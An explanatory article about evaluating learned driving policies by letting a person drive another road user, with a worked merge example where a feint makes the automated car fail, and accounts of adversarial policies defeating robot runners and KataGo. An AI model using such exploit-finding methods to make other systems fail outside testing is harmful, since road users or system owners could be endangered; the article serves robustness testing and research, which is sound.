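# Testing a learned driving policy by letting a person control another road user

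## What is tested, and what the person controls

Interactive human testing evaluates automated driving software by having a person control another road user, usually a second car and sometimes a pedestrian or a bicycle. The software has to handle whatever that person does. Researchers run these tests mostly in driving simulators and occasionally on closed tracks.

In one test, with a layout from *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025), an automated car drives in the through lane of a motorway with a limit of 80 km/h. A participant drives a car on the slip road, using a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Cruise control first sets the speed of both cars, so that they reach the merge under the same conditions in every trial. A road sign and a tone then signal that she can use the pedals. She can accelerate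 and merge in front of the automated car, or brake and merge behind it. The trial ends when the first car reaches the end of the road. The researchers asked their 20 participants to drive as they usually would. A less cooperative participant might also feint by edging towards the lane until the automated car slows down, then falling back, so that the automated car has braked unnecessarily.

An encounter is one such trial, from a set start to a set end. The human-controlled road user is the participant's car. The software in the other car is a policy, a rule that turns what a vehicle observes into steering, braking and acceleration. The policies discussed here are learned through training rather than written by hand by engineers. The tested policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed for the whole test.

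### How a policy learns to drive

The training method matters to the test because it determines which other road users the policy has already dealt with. In imitation learning, these are the people in the recordings. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe the simplest version, behaviour cloning. Given N recorded situations sᵢ, each with the action aᵢ that an expert took, training adjusts the policy π to minimise the average mismatch, (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ), where ℓ might be the squared difference between the policy's steering angle and the expert's. The well-known weakness is that small errors take the car into situations absent from the recordings, where the errors compound.

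Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The policy acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward rₜ after each step t. Training shifts it towards actions that raise the expected total Σ γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Designers choose the reward. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a very simple one: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

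Self-play is reinforcement learning in traffic made up of copies of the policy itself. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, placed 32 vehicles at a time in a 200-metre square of the map of Tartu, Estonia. They drew the reward weights at random for each vehicle, so that some avoided collisions at all costs while others largely ignored them. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports 1.6 billion km of simulated driving with no human data. The copies only have to fit in with one another. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that if a policy is rewarded only for arriving safely, it could drive backwards or keep to the wrong side of the road, and their method adds 30 minutes of human driving to correct for this.

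### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the policy receives observations and proposes a path, and the evaluator scores the proposal while something else drives the vehicle. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a test with a real van in an empty car park. A rule-based program drove the van towards a parked vehicle, and a rope pulled a child-sized dummy out from behind the parked vehicle. Several versions of a vision-language-action model (a network that takes in images and text and outputs driving actions) received the same observations.

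In a closed-loop test, the policy's output moves the car, and the policy must then act on the view from the car's new position. Training for closed-loop driving does not necessarily improve open-loop scores. In simulation, the version of the model whose final training was closed-loop had an open-loop collision-free rate of 0.534, compared with 0.765 for the version whose final training was open-loop. This may be because the closed-loop simulator executed only the first point of each planned path, whereas the open-loop score covered the whole path.

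The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" become ambiguous once there is other traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from recorded traffic, classes replay as the simplest form of closed-loop evaluation, since the tested car's own motion changes what it observes next. Scarì and colleagues call the same arrangement open-loop, because the other cars do not respond. There are two loops, one through the tested car's own position and one through the behaviour of other road users, and having a person control one of those road users closes both.

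### From watching to taking part

Ways of examining a policy differ in how much the other road user reacts to it. Passive observation ranks lowest, since nothing in a video reacts to anything, but it can still be informative. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations by their policy. In 62% of them, the junction was empty or the other vehicles did not matter. In 24%, the car stopped to give way, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. A count of violations alone would not have distinguished these cases. But because everything in a recording is fixed, including the policy's behaviour, the viewer can only judge what happened and cannot find out what the policy would have done if the approaching driver had hesitated.

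In a fixed scenario, only the tested policy can react to what happens. *DriveE2E* has every other road user repeat its recorded movement, whatever the tested car does. This is the fairest arrangement for comparing two policies, because both get the same traffic. However, a replayed car can run into the back of a tested car that is in its way, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately. Testers can also write the trajectories themselves. Sisask and colleagues sent a pedestrian over a crosswalk along a set path in 64 scenarios. The tested car stopped in 14% of them, passed in front of the pedestrian in 15% and passed behind in 71%. Those figures are for a pedestrian who keeps walking whatever the car does, and a real one might well stop on seeing the car.

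Scripted traffic follows a fixed rule, but its movements vary. One common rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a car's acceleration to keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. A car following this rule brakes for the tested policy but has few other responses. Rahmani and colleagues note that such rules capture traffic in the aggregate better than the variety of individual drivers. When Sisask and colleagues ran their policy in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another came the other way. Both cars braked in time, but neither then did anything to clear the road, whereas a person presumably would have.

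Traffic made of copies of the tested policy is a special case because the copies react fluently but follow the policy's own conventions. Sisask and colleagues sent pairs of copies towards junctions and roundabouts in 63 scenarios, with a stop line on the side road. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scenario. The copies shared a convention for who goes first that an outside driver would have no way of knowing.

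An adversarial algorithm has a fixed goal, to make the tested policy fail, and its movements follow from that goal. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) froze the weights of the tested cars and trained another car against them for 101 episodes, rewarding it either for collisions or for forcing a car out of its lane. The baseline was the same tested cars driving without an adversary. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) needs only two episodes. The first replays steady traffic and records the tested car's trajectory. The platform uses that record to select a hostile but physically plausible trajectory for a neighbouring vehicle, which it applies in the second episode. The opponent adapts between episodes but not during them, so the second episode is in effect a fixed scenario aimed at one policy. Physical plausibility is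 a much weaker requirement than human plausibility, so these opponents may behave in ways no driver would.

When a person drives, the tester fixes the road, the starting positions, the policy's frozen weights and the instructions, but controls little else. The participant reacts during each encounter, remembers it, and starts the next one with expectations about how the automated car behaves. This can produce situations that nobody thought to script, but it also makes the test vary somewhat between participants. Recording the encounters restores some repeatability. *CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) describes a simulator that logs what the person and the automated car did and exports the log as a scenario file. A second policy can then be tested against the person's recorded movements, although these no longer change in response to the automated car.

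### Three other designs called "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" covers this design and several others, which differ in which car the person controls and in what may change. In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), 40 participants watched a policy during training and took over the learning car's steering wheel whenever they thought the policy was going wrong. The simulator received the action I·a(human) + (1 − I)·a(policy), where I is 1 while the person intervenes and 0 otherwise. The human actions were also added to the stored experience from which the policy learned, so each intervention could alter its weights. In an interactive test, the person controls another road user and the policy's weights stay fixed. A policy trained with human interventions can later face a human-controlled opponent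 in such a test, which measures the policy rather than improving it.

A safety driver also sits in the automated car, ready to take over. Research on this arrangement usually examines the handover and how the person drives afterward. Popular Science's *New study* reported on a Stanford University experiment in which a car drove itself to the start of a 15-second course and 22 drivers then had to steer it down a straight and through a lane change. The concern was that people may not take control smoothly.

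Finally, some studies examine how people respond to a car that is presented as automated but isn't. Scarì and colleagues describe the "reverse Wizard-of-Oz" version, in which participants in a simulator believe that another human is driving a car that in fact follows a program. This reverses the roles in a fixed scenario, since the car's behaviour is held constant and researchers measure the person's response. Researchers can learn a good deal about drivers from such studies, but not how a driving policy would react, because no policy is being tested.

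### Three roles for the participant

Participants also differ in what they are trying to achieve. Some act as ordinary road users, trying to get somewhere and behaving as they would in normal traffic. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) gave 21 people a view from above and a keyboard, and asked them to reach the target lane safely and naturally before the road ended. Each drove 18 trials, and the researchers did not tell them that software was driving the other car.

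A self-interested road user wants something the tested car can obstruct, such as a high score or a fast time. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), participants practised on roads without automated cars until they consistently scored at expert level. They then met an automated car designed to slow them down, and by the end of the experiment they were passing it more often. A self-interested driver need not want a crash, but has good reason to look for and keep using exploits, which are repeatable ways of acting that make the tested policy fail or give way.

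A deliberate adversary wants the tested policy to fail. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, tested a full-size automated car in a lane swap, where two cars start side by side and must trade lanes within a limited distance. The human-controlled car swerved blindly towards the automated one. For safety, the human-controlled car was either a virtual car steered with a joystick or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled model, fitted with a mast so that the automated car's laser sensors could detect it.

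Leung and colleagues compute the set of relative positions and speeds from which a person can force a collision whatever the automated car does, and they constrain their controller to stay out of that set. Because such situations exist, a collision with an adversary does not by itself prove a fault in the tested policy.

The roles are defined by the participant's aims, and the same cut-in could come from habit, haste or malice. Instructions push a participant towards one role but don't guarantee it.

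### From 2016 to the tools of 2026

The early work tested planners, programs that repeatedly compute a new path from a model of the situation. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that made use of how an automated car's behaviour changes what the drivers around it do. It merged in front of a person to make them slow down, or backed up slightly at a junction to get them to go first. The planner relied on a model of human drivers, so the next step was to let actual people drive the other car.

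The samples were small. Scarì and colleagues reviewed the field and counted eight participants in an influential study by Sadigh's group, which used a top-down simulator. Two later studies of lane changes reported only single trials. In one of the most thorough evaluations they found, which tested intersections, each of the 24 participants had only three trials with the controller. They suggest that the aim was often to show that a controller could run in real time with a person present. In their own merging experiment, each driver had 40 trials, half of them against the automated car, which ran an adapted version of the planner from Sadigh's group.

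Purpose-built tools are recent. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) has an online demonstration in which anyone can hold down a key to take over one car in traffic made up of trained agents. *CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) lets a person drive, with a steering wheel or a keyboard, against motion planners from CommonRoad, an established collection of planning benchmarks. A master's thesis at Aalto University, *Human-in-the-loop evaluation of autonomous driving agents in CARLA*, connects a steering wheel to CARLA and tests four trained models against a human driver in three situations: following, a static blockage and a sudden cut-in. It reports failures that scripted traffic seldom triggers. The thesis tested learned policies, whereas *CommonRoad-Game* and the experiments of Sadigh's group and of Scarì and colleagues tested planners.

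## Why a person in control can bring out behaviour that fixed scenarios miss

Testers only see how a policy behaves in the situations that arise, and the other road user helps determine those situations. A two-player Markov game, a standard model of two decision-makers in one environment, describes this precisely. The state s contains everything that matters about the encounter at one moment, such as both cars' positions and speeds, and the tested policy's memory of recent observations if it keeps one. At each step, the tested policy π picks an action a, the other road user σ picks an action b, and the next state s′ is drawn from a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a, b) that depends on the current state and both actions.

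Over an encounter of T steps, the visitation distribution gives the share of time that the encounter is expected to spend in each state:

d(s; π, σ) = (1/T) Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s | π, σ)

Changing the opponent σ changes d, even with the same policy π. For a set Ω of possible opponents, the reachable set R(π, Ω) contains every state s for which d(s; π, σ) is above zero for at least one σ in Ω. If a fault appears only in states outside R(π, Ω), a test that draws its opponents from Ω will never find it, however many times the test is run.

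In a fixed scenario, the other car's action b depends only on the time t, so b = σ(t). When a person controls that car, her action depends on h, what has happened so far in the encounter, and m, what she remembers of earlier encounters, so b ~ σ(· | h, m). She could in principle drive any trajectory in a scenario bank, and many that are not in it.

Every state that a person can get the tested car into can also be reached by some script. If she records her actions and replays them from the same start, the same state comes up again with a probability above zero (with certainty, if neither the policy nor the simulator uses random numbers). But a tester has only tens or thousands of scripts, and she had to choose them before knowing how the policy would respond. A person controlling another road user can watch how the policy responds and choose her next action to steer the car toward a particular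 state.

When a driving policy acts partly at random, a person can bring out faults that a fixed script is likely to miss. Suppose the tested car yields at one of four moments, each equally likely, and a fault appears only if the other car speeds up straight afterwards. A script with one burst of acceleration has a one in four chance of speeding up at the right moment. If the fault needs three such matches in a row, the chance falls to 1 in 64. A driver who waits for the car to yield and then reacts can get all three right nearly every time, provided each moment lasts longer than her reaction time.

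Freezing the policy's weights also helps the participant, because whatever she learns about the tested car in one encounter still holds in the next. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that fixing one player's policy turns the two-player game into a one-player problem. The fixed policy becomes part of the environment, and the transitions become P′(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, b). They consider a fixed policy realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

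### A merge in numbers

In an invented example, the tested car is on a slip road and has to pull out ahead of a human-controlled car in the through lane. Both start at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and a lane change takes three seconds. Once a second, the policy predicts the gap between the two cars at the end of a lane change, assuming the other car keeps its present speed. If the current gap is g metres and the other car is slower by u m/s, the predicted gap is g + 3u metres. If this is at least 15 m, the tested car pulls out and does not turn back. Otherwise it waits. The tester counts a failure if the real gap at the end of the lane change is under 5 m.

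The policy passes all ten fixed scenarios, which combine five starting gaps (10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 m) with two scripts. In the first script, the other car keeps its speed. In the second, it gains 3 m/s over the first three seconds, which shortens the final gap by 4.5 m. The tested car waits in both scenarios that start with a 10 m gap. It pulls out in the remaining eight, where the smallest final gap is 10.5 m.

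Now a participant starts 10 m behind the tested car. She keeps her speed on her first try and speeds up on her second, and the car waits both times. On her third she eases off and loses 2 m/s in the first second. The gap is now 11 m, the predicted final gap is 11 + 3 × 2 = 17 m, and the car pulls out. She stays slow, so the final gap is 17 m, as predicted. But she has noticed that the car moved as soon as she eased off. On her fourth try she eases off again, then gains 6 m/s while the car is changing lanes, and the final gap is 8 m. On her fifth she does the same but gains 9 m/s. The final gap is 17 − 13.5 = 3.5 m, and she is closing at 7 m/s, which leaves half a second before impact.

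The grid below sorts lane changes by the gap when the tested car pulls out and by how the other car changes speed during the lane change. Filled cells show the final gap.

| Gap at pull-out | Loses 3 m/s | Keeps speed | Gains 3 m/s | Gains 6 m/s | Gains 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to under 15 m | | person: 17 m | | person: 8 m | person: 3.5 m |
| 15 to under 20 m | | script: 15 m | script: 10.5 m | | |
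| 20 to under 25 m | | script: 20 m | script: 15.5 m | | |
| 25 to under 30 m | | script: 25 m | script: 20.5 m | | |
| 30 to under 35 m | | script: 30 m | script: 25.5 m | | |

The ten scripts reach eight of the 25 cells, and the participant reaches three more, including the one with the failure. No script could have reached the top row, because the tested car accepts a gap that small only when the other car is slower, and no scripted car slows down.

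Her fifth try can be recorded as an eleventh fixed scenario, which will produce the same failure against the same policy every time. Suppose the developers respond by raising the threshold from 15 m to 18 m. In the replay, the new version predicts 17 m, waits and passes the test. But if she eases off slightly harder, losing 2.3 m/s instead of 2, the prediction rises to 18.05 m. The car pulls out, and after the same burst of acceleration she is 4.55 m behind it. The recording no longer exposes the weakness after the policy changes, but a person can still find it by adjusting her driving. Her acceleration makes the gap 13.5 m smaller than the policy predicted, so the threshold would have to be at least 18.5 m to defeat the feint.

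### Reach is not coverage

The example overstates the participant's advantage over fixed scripts. Her feint lasts four seconds, in which she eases off for one second and accelerates for three. If a scripted car can lose 2 m/s, keep its speed or gain 3 m/s in each second, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible scripts from that starting position, and exactly one of them produces the failure. A fast simulator can run all 81 in moments, finding the feint and also showing that the other 80 scripts are harmless, which she cannot do in five tries. Running every script becomes impractical as encounters get longer, however. A twelve-second encounter allows 531,441 scripts, and a second car would square that number.

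People also repeat themselves. A participant who finds a feint that works has good reason to use it again, especially if she gets points for it. Suppose she has 40 encounters that fall within the grid, with 80% in three favourite cells and the rest spread evenly over the other 22. The expected number of different cells she reaches is Σᵢ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)⁴⁰), or about ten, where pᵢ is the chance that an encounter lands in cell i. A tester who deliberately spread 40 scripts over the grid could cover all 25.

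The range of situations a person could bring about is a poor guide to coverage, the share of situations that a session actually brings about. Estimating that share from recordings is a separate problem. Recruiting more people may increase coverage more than running longer sessions. The visitation distribution for a group is the average of its members' distributions, so ten drivers with different habits could well cover more than one driver with ten times as many encounters.

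Coverage is also an imperfect goal for someone looking for faults. Most of the 25 cells are harmless, so a session that visits only three of them is still a good one if it includes the cell with the fault. The participant based her fourth try on what she saw in her third, whereas a bank of 40 scripts written in advance can't change in response to an unexpected result.

### When an algorithm searches better

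An adversarial algorithm can also react, and it can run far more encounters than a person can. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a car to obstruct a tested car at a junction, during a motorway lane change and at a merge, using 200,000 training steps per scenario. The car could only slow down, cruise or speed up. A setting α between 0 and π/2 controlled its hostility more exactly than any instruction to a participant could. The reward was sin α times a score for obstructing the tested car, plus cos α times a score for its own progress, with further terms for leaving the road and for collisions. The tester begins at the lowest of five levels and moves up until the tested car fails.

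Guo and colleagues counted a decision failure when the other car had the right of way and the tested car failed to give way or to reduce the risk. For one tested car, trained by reinforcement learning, the failure rate was 0% at the two lowest levels, 44% at the third, and 100% and 96% at the top two. The jump at the third level is less informative than it looks because the reward penalised collisions at the two lowest levels and rewarded them from the third level up, although the stated aim was to expose weaknesses without causing crashes. A "successful confrontation" could in theory mean making the tested car brake hard or yield, but the success rate equals the collision rate in every row of the results. The levels seem to separate avoiding crashes from seeking them more than they grade the difficulty of a test.

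An algorithm rewarded for crashes will often cause them itself, so Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AED*, count only crashes for which the tested policy is responsible. A large language model writes several reward functions for one type of accident, and a human evaluator watches videos of the results and picks the best function. Two or three adversarial cars train for 10 million steps. In one case, where the target was a faulty left lane change by the tested car, 37% of the trajectories were accidents of the intended kind and 62% were accidents that did not qualify. The researchers then trained a second reward model to tell the intended accidents from the rest, and the share of intended accidents rose to 89%.

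The results depended heavily on the road. On a simulated highway, against one of the tested policies, the new method's two adversarial cars brought about a left-lane-change accident that was the policy's fault in 100% of runs, compared with 34% for an earlier method with a hand-written reward. At a roundabout, the new method's rate for the same type of accident never exceeded 9%. The earlier method also tended to find only one or two types of failure in three training runs, because reinforcement learning settles on whatever earns reward most easily. The new method found three or close to three, which was the maximum because the researchers had named the types in advance.

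That dependence on a stated target is probably the clearest difference between the two kinds of search. An algorithm is well suited to finding failures that a program can detect, in a simulator that runs fast. At ten steps a second, 10 million steps would take 278 hours of driving, which is feasible in simulation but not on a closed track. When trials are that slow, a person has the advantage of already knowing how drivers deal with one another. The participant in the merge example needed only five tries because she already knew that slowing down can look like an invitation. A person can also notice and investigate odd behaviour that no reward function covers.

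Her driving is also plausible, at least in the sense that a human produced it with human eyesight and reaction times. But it may still be unrealistic, because nobody gets hurt in a simulator and people may take risks there that they would never take on a road.

### What models of human road users add

Testers can also put a model of human behaviour into the simulator and search for hard encounters that it can produce. Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, object to training simulated pedestrians to collide with cars, because developers who tune a controller against them may make it too cautious around real people. They used a model that has human-like limits on perception, decisions and movement, and a separate set of parameters for each simulated individual.

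In one study, a car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h. For each of 100 simulated pedestrians, a search algorithm ran 60 crossings, varying only how many seconds away the car was when the pedestrian appeared. It looked for the shortest time between the car and the pedestrian passing the point where their paths crossed. Any crossing with a gap under 1.5 seconds went into the set of hard cases. The search could pick an awkward moment, but it could not make a pedestrian act out of character. Across the whole study, unsafe encounters occurred only with certain individuals in certain conditions, so a tester who had recruited five real people might have met none of those individuals.

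The model's range of behaviour limits what such a search can find. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) collected ten crossing behaviours documented in studies of real pedestrians, such as hesitating at the kerb, accepting smaller gaps after a long wait, and turning back after stepping out. By their count, CARLA's built-in pedestrian reproduces three of the ten, and a "suicidal pedestrian" model trained to hit cars reproduces none.

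Their own simulated pedestrian perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, and those imprecisely. It reconsiders every 0.3 seconds and starts to move after a further delay of 0.35 seconds on average. Within those limits, it learned through reinforcement learning when to stop, walk, run or step back. Its behaviour generally matched the direction of the documented effects. Over 6,000 simulated crossings, for instance, the odds of hesitation rose almost twelvefold with each step from low to medium to high traffic density. Such a pedestrian would test the policy of Sisask and colleagues harder than one who walks over the crosswalk at a steady pace. But it starts every crossing afresh and needs further training to make a lasting adjustment, whereas a real pedestrian who finds that a certain car always stops may begin to step out without looking.

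*LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models drivers by distorting what they see. The decision rule in each simulated car stays the same, but an aggressive driver perceives the vehicles ahead as further away than they are, and a drunk one perceives straight lane markings as curved. A language model writes the code for these distortions. The researchers tested InterFuser, a strong driving model, in a CARLA town with 30 such cars at a time. Its driving score fell by between 15% and 65%, depending on the other drivers' traits, and by 37% when the town had a mixture of three driver types.

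The paper also reports up to 68% more failures than in standard traffic, but that figure seems to be the largest drop in driving score among the tested models (67.6%), not a count of failures. A lower score also does not show that the tested system was at fault. In one of the three crashes that Li and colleagues present as failures of the tested system, a tired driver reacts late and hits the tested car after it brakes abruptly.

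Models like these need few resources to run, and they avoid some of the most extreme behaviour that an unrestricted adversary would produce. However, they cannot produce a kind of behaviour that nobody built in or trained for. It probably makes sense to test policies with algorithms and models first, and to use human participants only for the policies that pass.

### Evidence from games

Games provide some of the clearest evidence that a policy can do well against normal opponents and still lose to a strange one. Gleave and colleagues studied simulated humanoid robots trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The researchers kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner loses 86% of games against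 it, compared with 47% against a normal blocker.

The blocker wins without physically obstructing the runner. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the sight of the blocker's body must have been what disrupted it. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time. The opponent had to be adapted to this particular runner, as one would expect from the visitation argument. Further training against the new blocker protected the runner from it, but when the researchers repeated the search, they found another blocker that won through physical interference.

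Even much stronger players can have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried the same approach on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricks KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. It otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three cannot be ranked by strength.

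Attempts to defend KataGo had limited success. An earlier adversary had tricked it into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers added a rule that prevented this, ran the search again, and found the ring attack. The attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo with the added rule and no look-ahead. Looking ahead helped, but the attack still won 72% of games when KataGo, without the added rule, examined ten million positions per move. Versions of KataGo trained specifically against the ring attack still had the underlying weakness.

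Human experts learned the ring attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently. This is encouraging for testing a policy with people, because it means that a weakness found by an algorithm can be simple enough for a person to exploit. However, the algorithm needed a great deal of computation and the ability to query KataGo's network at will to find the weakness, so the result is not evidence that people would have discovered it themselves.

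An exploit is also weaker evidence of a flaw in a driving policy than in a Go policy. Gleave and colleagues chose games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because in a cooperative activity such as driving even the best possible policy may be exploitable. A car that always brakes when someone edges into its path will lose its turn to anyone willing to do so. It could discourage them only by sometimes not braking, which most people would consider worse.

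### Policies that count on cooperation

A driving policy trained by self-play may also fail when the other driver is not hostile. During training, the policy encounters d(s; π, π), the situations that arise among copies of itself. Randomised rewards widen that range, but every driver in it has learned alongside the others. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles, and the unresolved stand-offs in CARLA are one sign of this.

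Their training records support this. Each vehicle put a random weight between 0 and 1 on avoiding collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the two vehicles had a weight below 0.1, although fewer than a fifth of all pairs would include such a vehicle. The other vehicle's weight made little difference. A careful driver could apparently do little to make up for a careless one. The researchers suggest this is because avoiding a collision is a joint effort.

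Sisask and colleagues also ran their policies in scenarios from recorded traffic, with the Intelligent Driver Model controlling the other cars, and reviewed 56 failures. In 11% of them, the tested car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or behind. A copy of the policy might have made room, but the scripted driver did not, and some human drivers wouldn't either.

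This affects the choice of participant. Someone has to look for a feint like the one in the merge example to expose it, but an ordinary driver may expose a reliance on cooperation just by carrying on where a copy would have moved over.

### Does control teach a person more than watching?

A person at the controls may also come to understand the policy better than someone who only watches, because they can test what caused its behaviour. On the participant's third try in the merge example, a viewer sees the other car slow down, the gap grow to 11 m and the tested car pull out. From that one encounter, the viewer cannot tell whether the tested car responded to the gap or to the slowing. The participant can find out by slowing down at a different gap.

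In a similar test, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025, *ASQ-IT*) gave a simulated highway car a hidden fault. It switched to trying to hit other vehicles whenever it was in a certain lane and directly alongside another car on one side. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered the change. Eight of them could ask for clips, for example by specifying the lanes where the car should start and finish. The other five had a fixed set of 40 clips, which an algorithm had chosen for importance and variety.

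The eight people who could ask for clips scored 1.88 out of 3 on average, against 1.4 for the five with the fixed set. Four of the eight named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five. The eight also watched fewer clips, 30 on average against 47. But the groups already differed before this stage. After everyone had seen the same two clips of the fault, the fixed-set group's first guesses scored 2.0 and the other group's scored 1.0. Amitai and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance, which would have been of little use with 13 people.

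The participants' behaviour is more informative than their scores. Three of the five who were given the fixed set of clips abandoned the correct trigger for a vaguer, partly correct one. All five complained of a lack of control over the clips, and four had trouble confirming or ruling out their ideas. One of them said that even a hundred videos would not help without a way to refute the idea. Six of the eight who could ask for clips revised their first guess, and four of those six improved it.

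A person who can only ask for clips still can't control what happens in them. One participant tried to set the car a harder task to see whether it would crash, and the experimenter had to explain that the system could only retrieve clips that matched a request. In a usability study of the tool, the researchers also asked 40 members of the public what they would like to see. The participants mostly mentioned critical situations, such as merges, obstacles and other cars braking. The tool made these hard or impossible to request, but a person who controls another car can create many of them.

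Amitai and colleagues did not compare controlling another road user with watching one, and neither did Sadigh's group or Scarì and colleagues in their driving experiments, so the idea that control teaches more is only a reasonable conjecture. A fair test would pair each driver with a viewer who watches a recording of the same encounters from the same seat, then ask both to predict what the tested car will do in new ones. Both would have seen the same events, so any advantage for the drivers would have to come from choosing and carrying out the actions themselves. The viewers might even do better, since driving takes attention and they would only have to watch the tested car.

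## What studies with people at the controls have found

Most experiments that put a person in the other car have tested planners, so there is little evidence on learned policies. The closest match is an Aalto master's thesis, *Human-in-the-loop evaluation of autonomous driving agents in CARLA*, which tested four trained networks.

### Trained networks and a human cut-in

Three of the networks, NEAT, TransFuser and InterFuser, are end-to-end models, which turn sensor readings into a path or driving commands. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, so it also produces text about its driving. The thesis ran all four through a framework called PCLA, which gives every agent the same interface and returns the agent's next action instead of moving the car itself (*PCLA*, 2025). A researcher can therefore swap one agent for another without changing the rest of the test.

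The sudden cut-in was consistently the hardest of the thesis's three situations, and most of the agents collided in it. According to the thesis, they did not predict far enough ahead and reacted too late. NEAT controlled its speed most steadily. SimLingo sometimes mentioned objects that were irrelevant or did not exist, and sometimes stated a sensible intention without driving safely. Several agents kept pressing the accelerator after hitting something.

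The thesis concludes that a human driver exposes failures that scripted traffic rarely triggers. The best support for that claim would be a comparison that keeps the same agents and starting positions, replaces the person with a scripted car, and counts the failures in each version. The abstract describes no such comparison, and it gives no collision rates, number of drivers or instructions to the driver. The claim may be true, but it seems to rest on a contrast with benchmarks in general.

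Testers could probably find some of these failures without a person at the controls. An agent that accelerates after an impact will presumably do so whoever caused the impact, so a script that reliably produces a crash would reveal the same fault. SimLingo's comments on absent objects could appear in any traffic, though somebody would have to read them to catch the error. The cut-in is also easy to script. In the experiments by Li, Wu and colleagues described earlier, simulated drivers with distorted perception lowered InterFuser's driving score by up to 65%.

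A person cutting in can time the move for when the agent has already committed to a maneuver. This advantage also makes the collisions hard to interpret. If she pulls in 4 m ahead of the agent while driving 5 m/s slower, the agent will hit her in 0.8 seconds unless it brakes, and perhaps no driver could have avoided the collision. The reported late reactions may also have a technical cause. A person drives in real time, and if the simulator does not wait for a large network to finish computing, the network's output arrives late.

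The thesis is therefore good evidence that trained networks can fail against a human driver in simple situations, but much weaker evidence that the failures required a human driver.

### Few collisions, but uneasy drivers

The Delft merging experiment, by contrast, had a proper baseline of human drivers, but it tested a planner and its participants were not trying to break anything. Scarì and colleagues divided their 20 participants into ten pairs, gave everyone a virtual-reality headset and told each pair that they would only meet each other. In half of the 40 trials, the other car was actually automated. The planner came from Sadigh's group, and Scarì's team had to adapt its model of the car's motion and re-tune its weights for the new setting, so a poor result could reflect the tuning as much as the method.

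Scarì and colleagues report 14 collisions across four conditions of 200 trials each. Three were between two human drivers and 11 involved the automated car, five with the participant on the motorway and six with the participant on the slip road. They found no statistically significant difference, but with so few collisions they could easily have missed a real difference. They left the collisions out of all further analysis because they wanted to study typical merges. That is reasonable, but someone testing for failures would start with those 14 trials.

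The other measures showed a clearer difference. Participants spent significantly more time looking at the automated car than at a human-driven one, whichever lane they were in. They also pressed buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt. When the merging car crossed the lane marking, they reported feeling safe less often, and unsafe more often, if the other car was automated. Scarì and colleagues point out that the planner would have looked about as good as a human driver if judged only on collisions and merging order.

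The researchers interpret longer looks as a sign of higher workload, but participants could also have looked longer because they recognised the automated cars. The automated cars were green and grey and the participants' cars were yellow and blue, so that people could describe them separately afterwards. Thirteen of the 20 participants said that the cars behaved differently depending on colour. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another called the green and grey cars reckless. After a few bad merges, a participant would have good reason to watch a green car before it did anything odd. People would learn this more slowly on a real road, where automated cars may be harder to identify.

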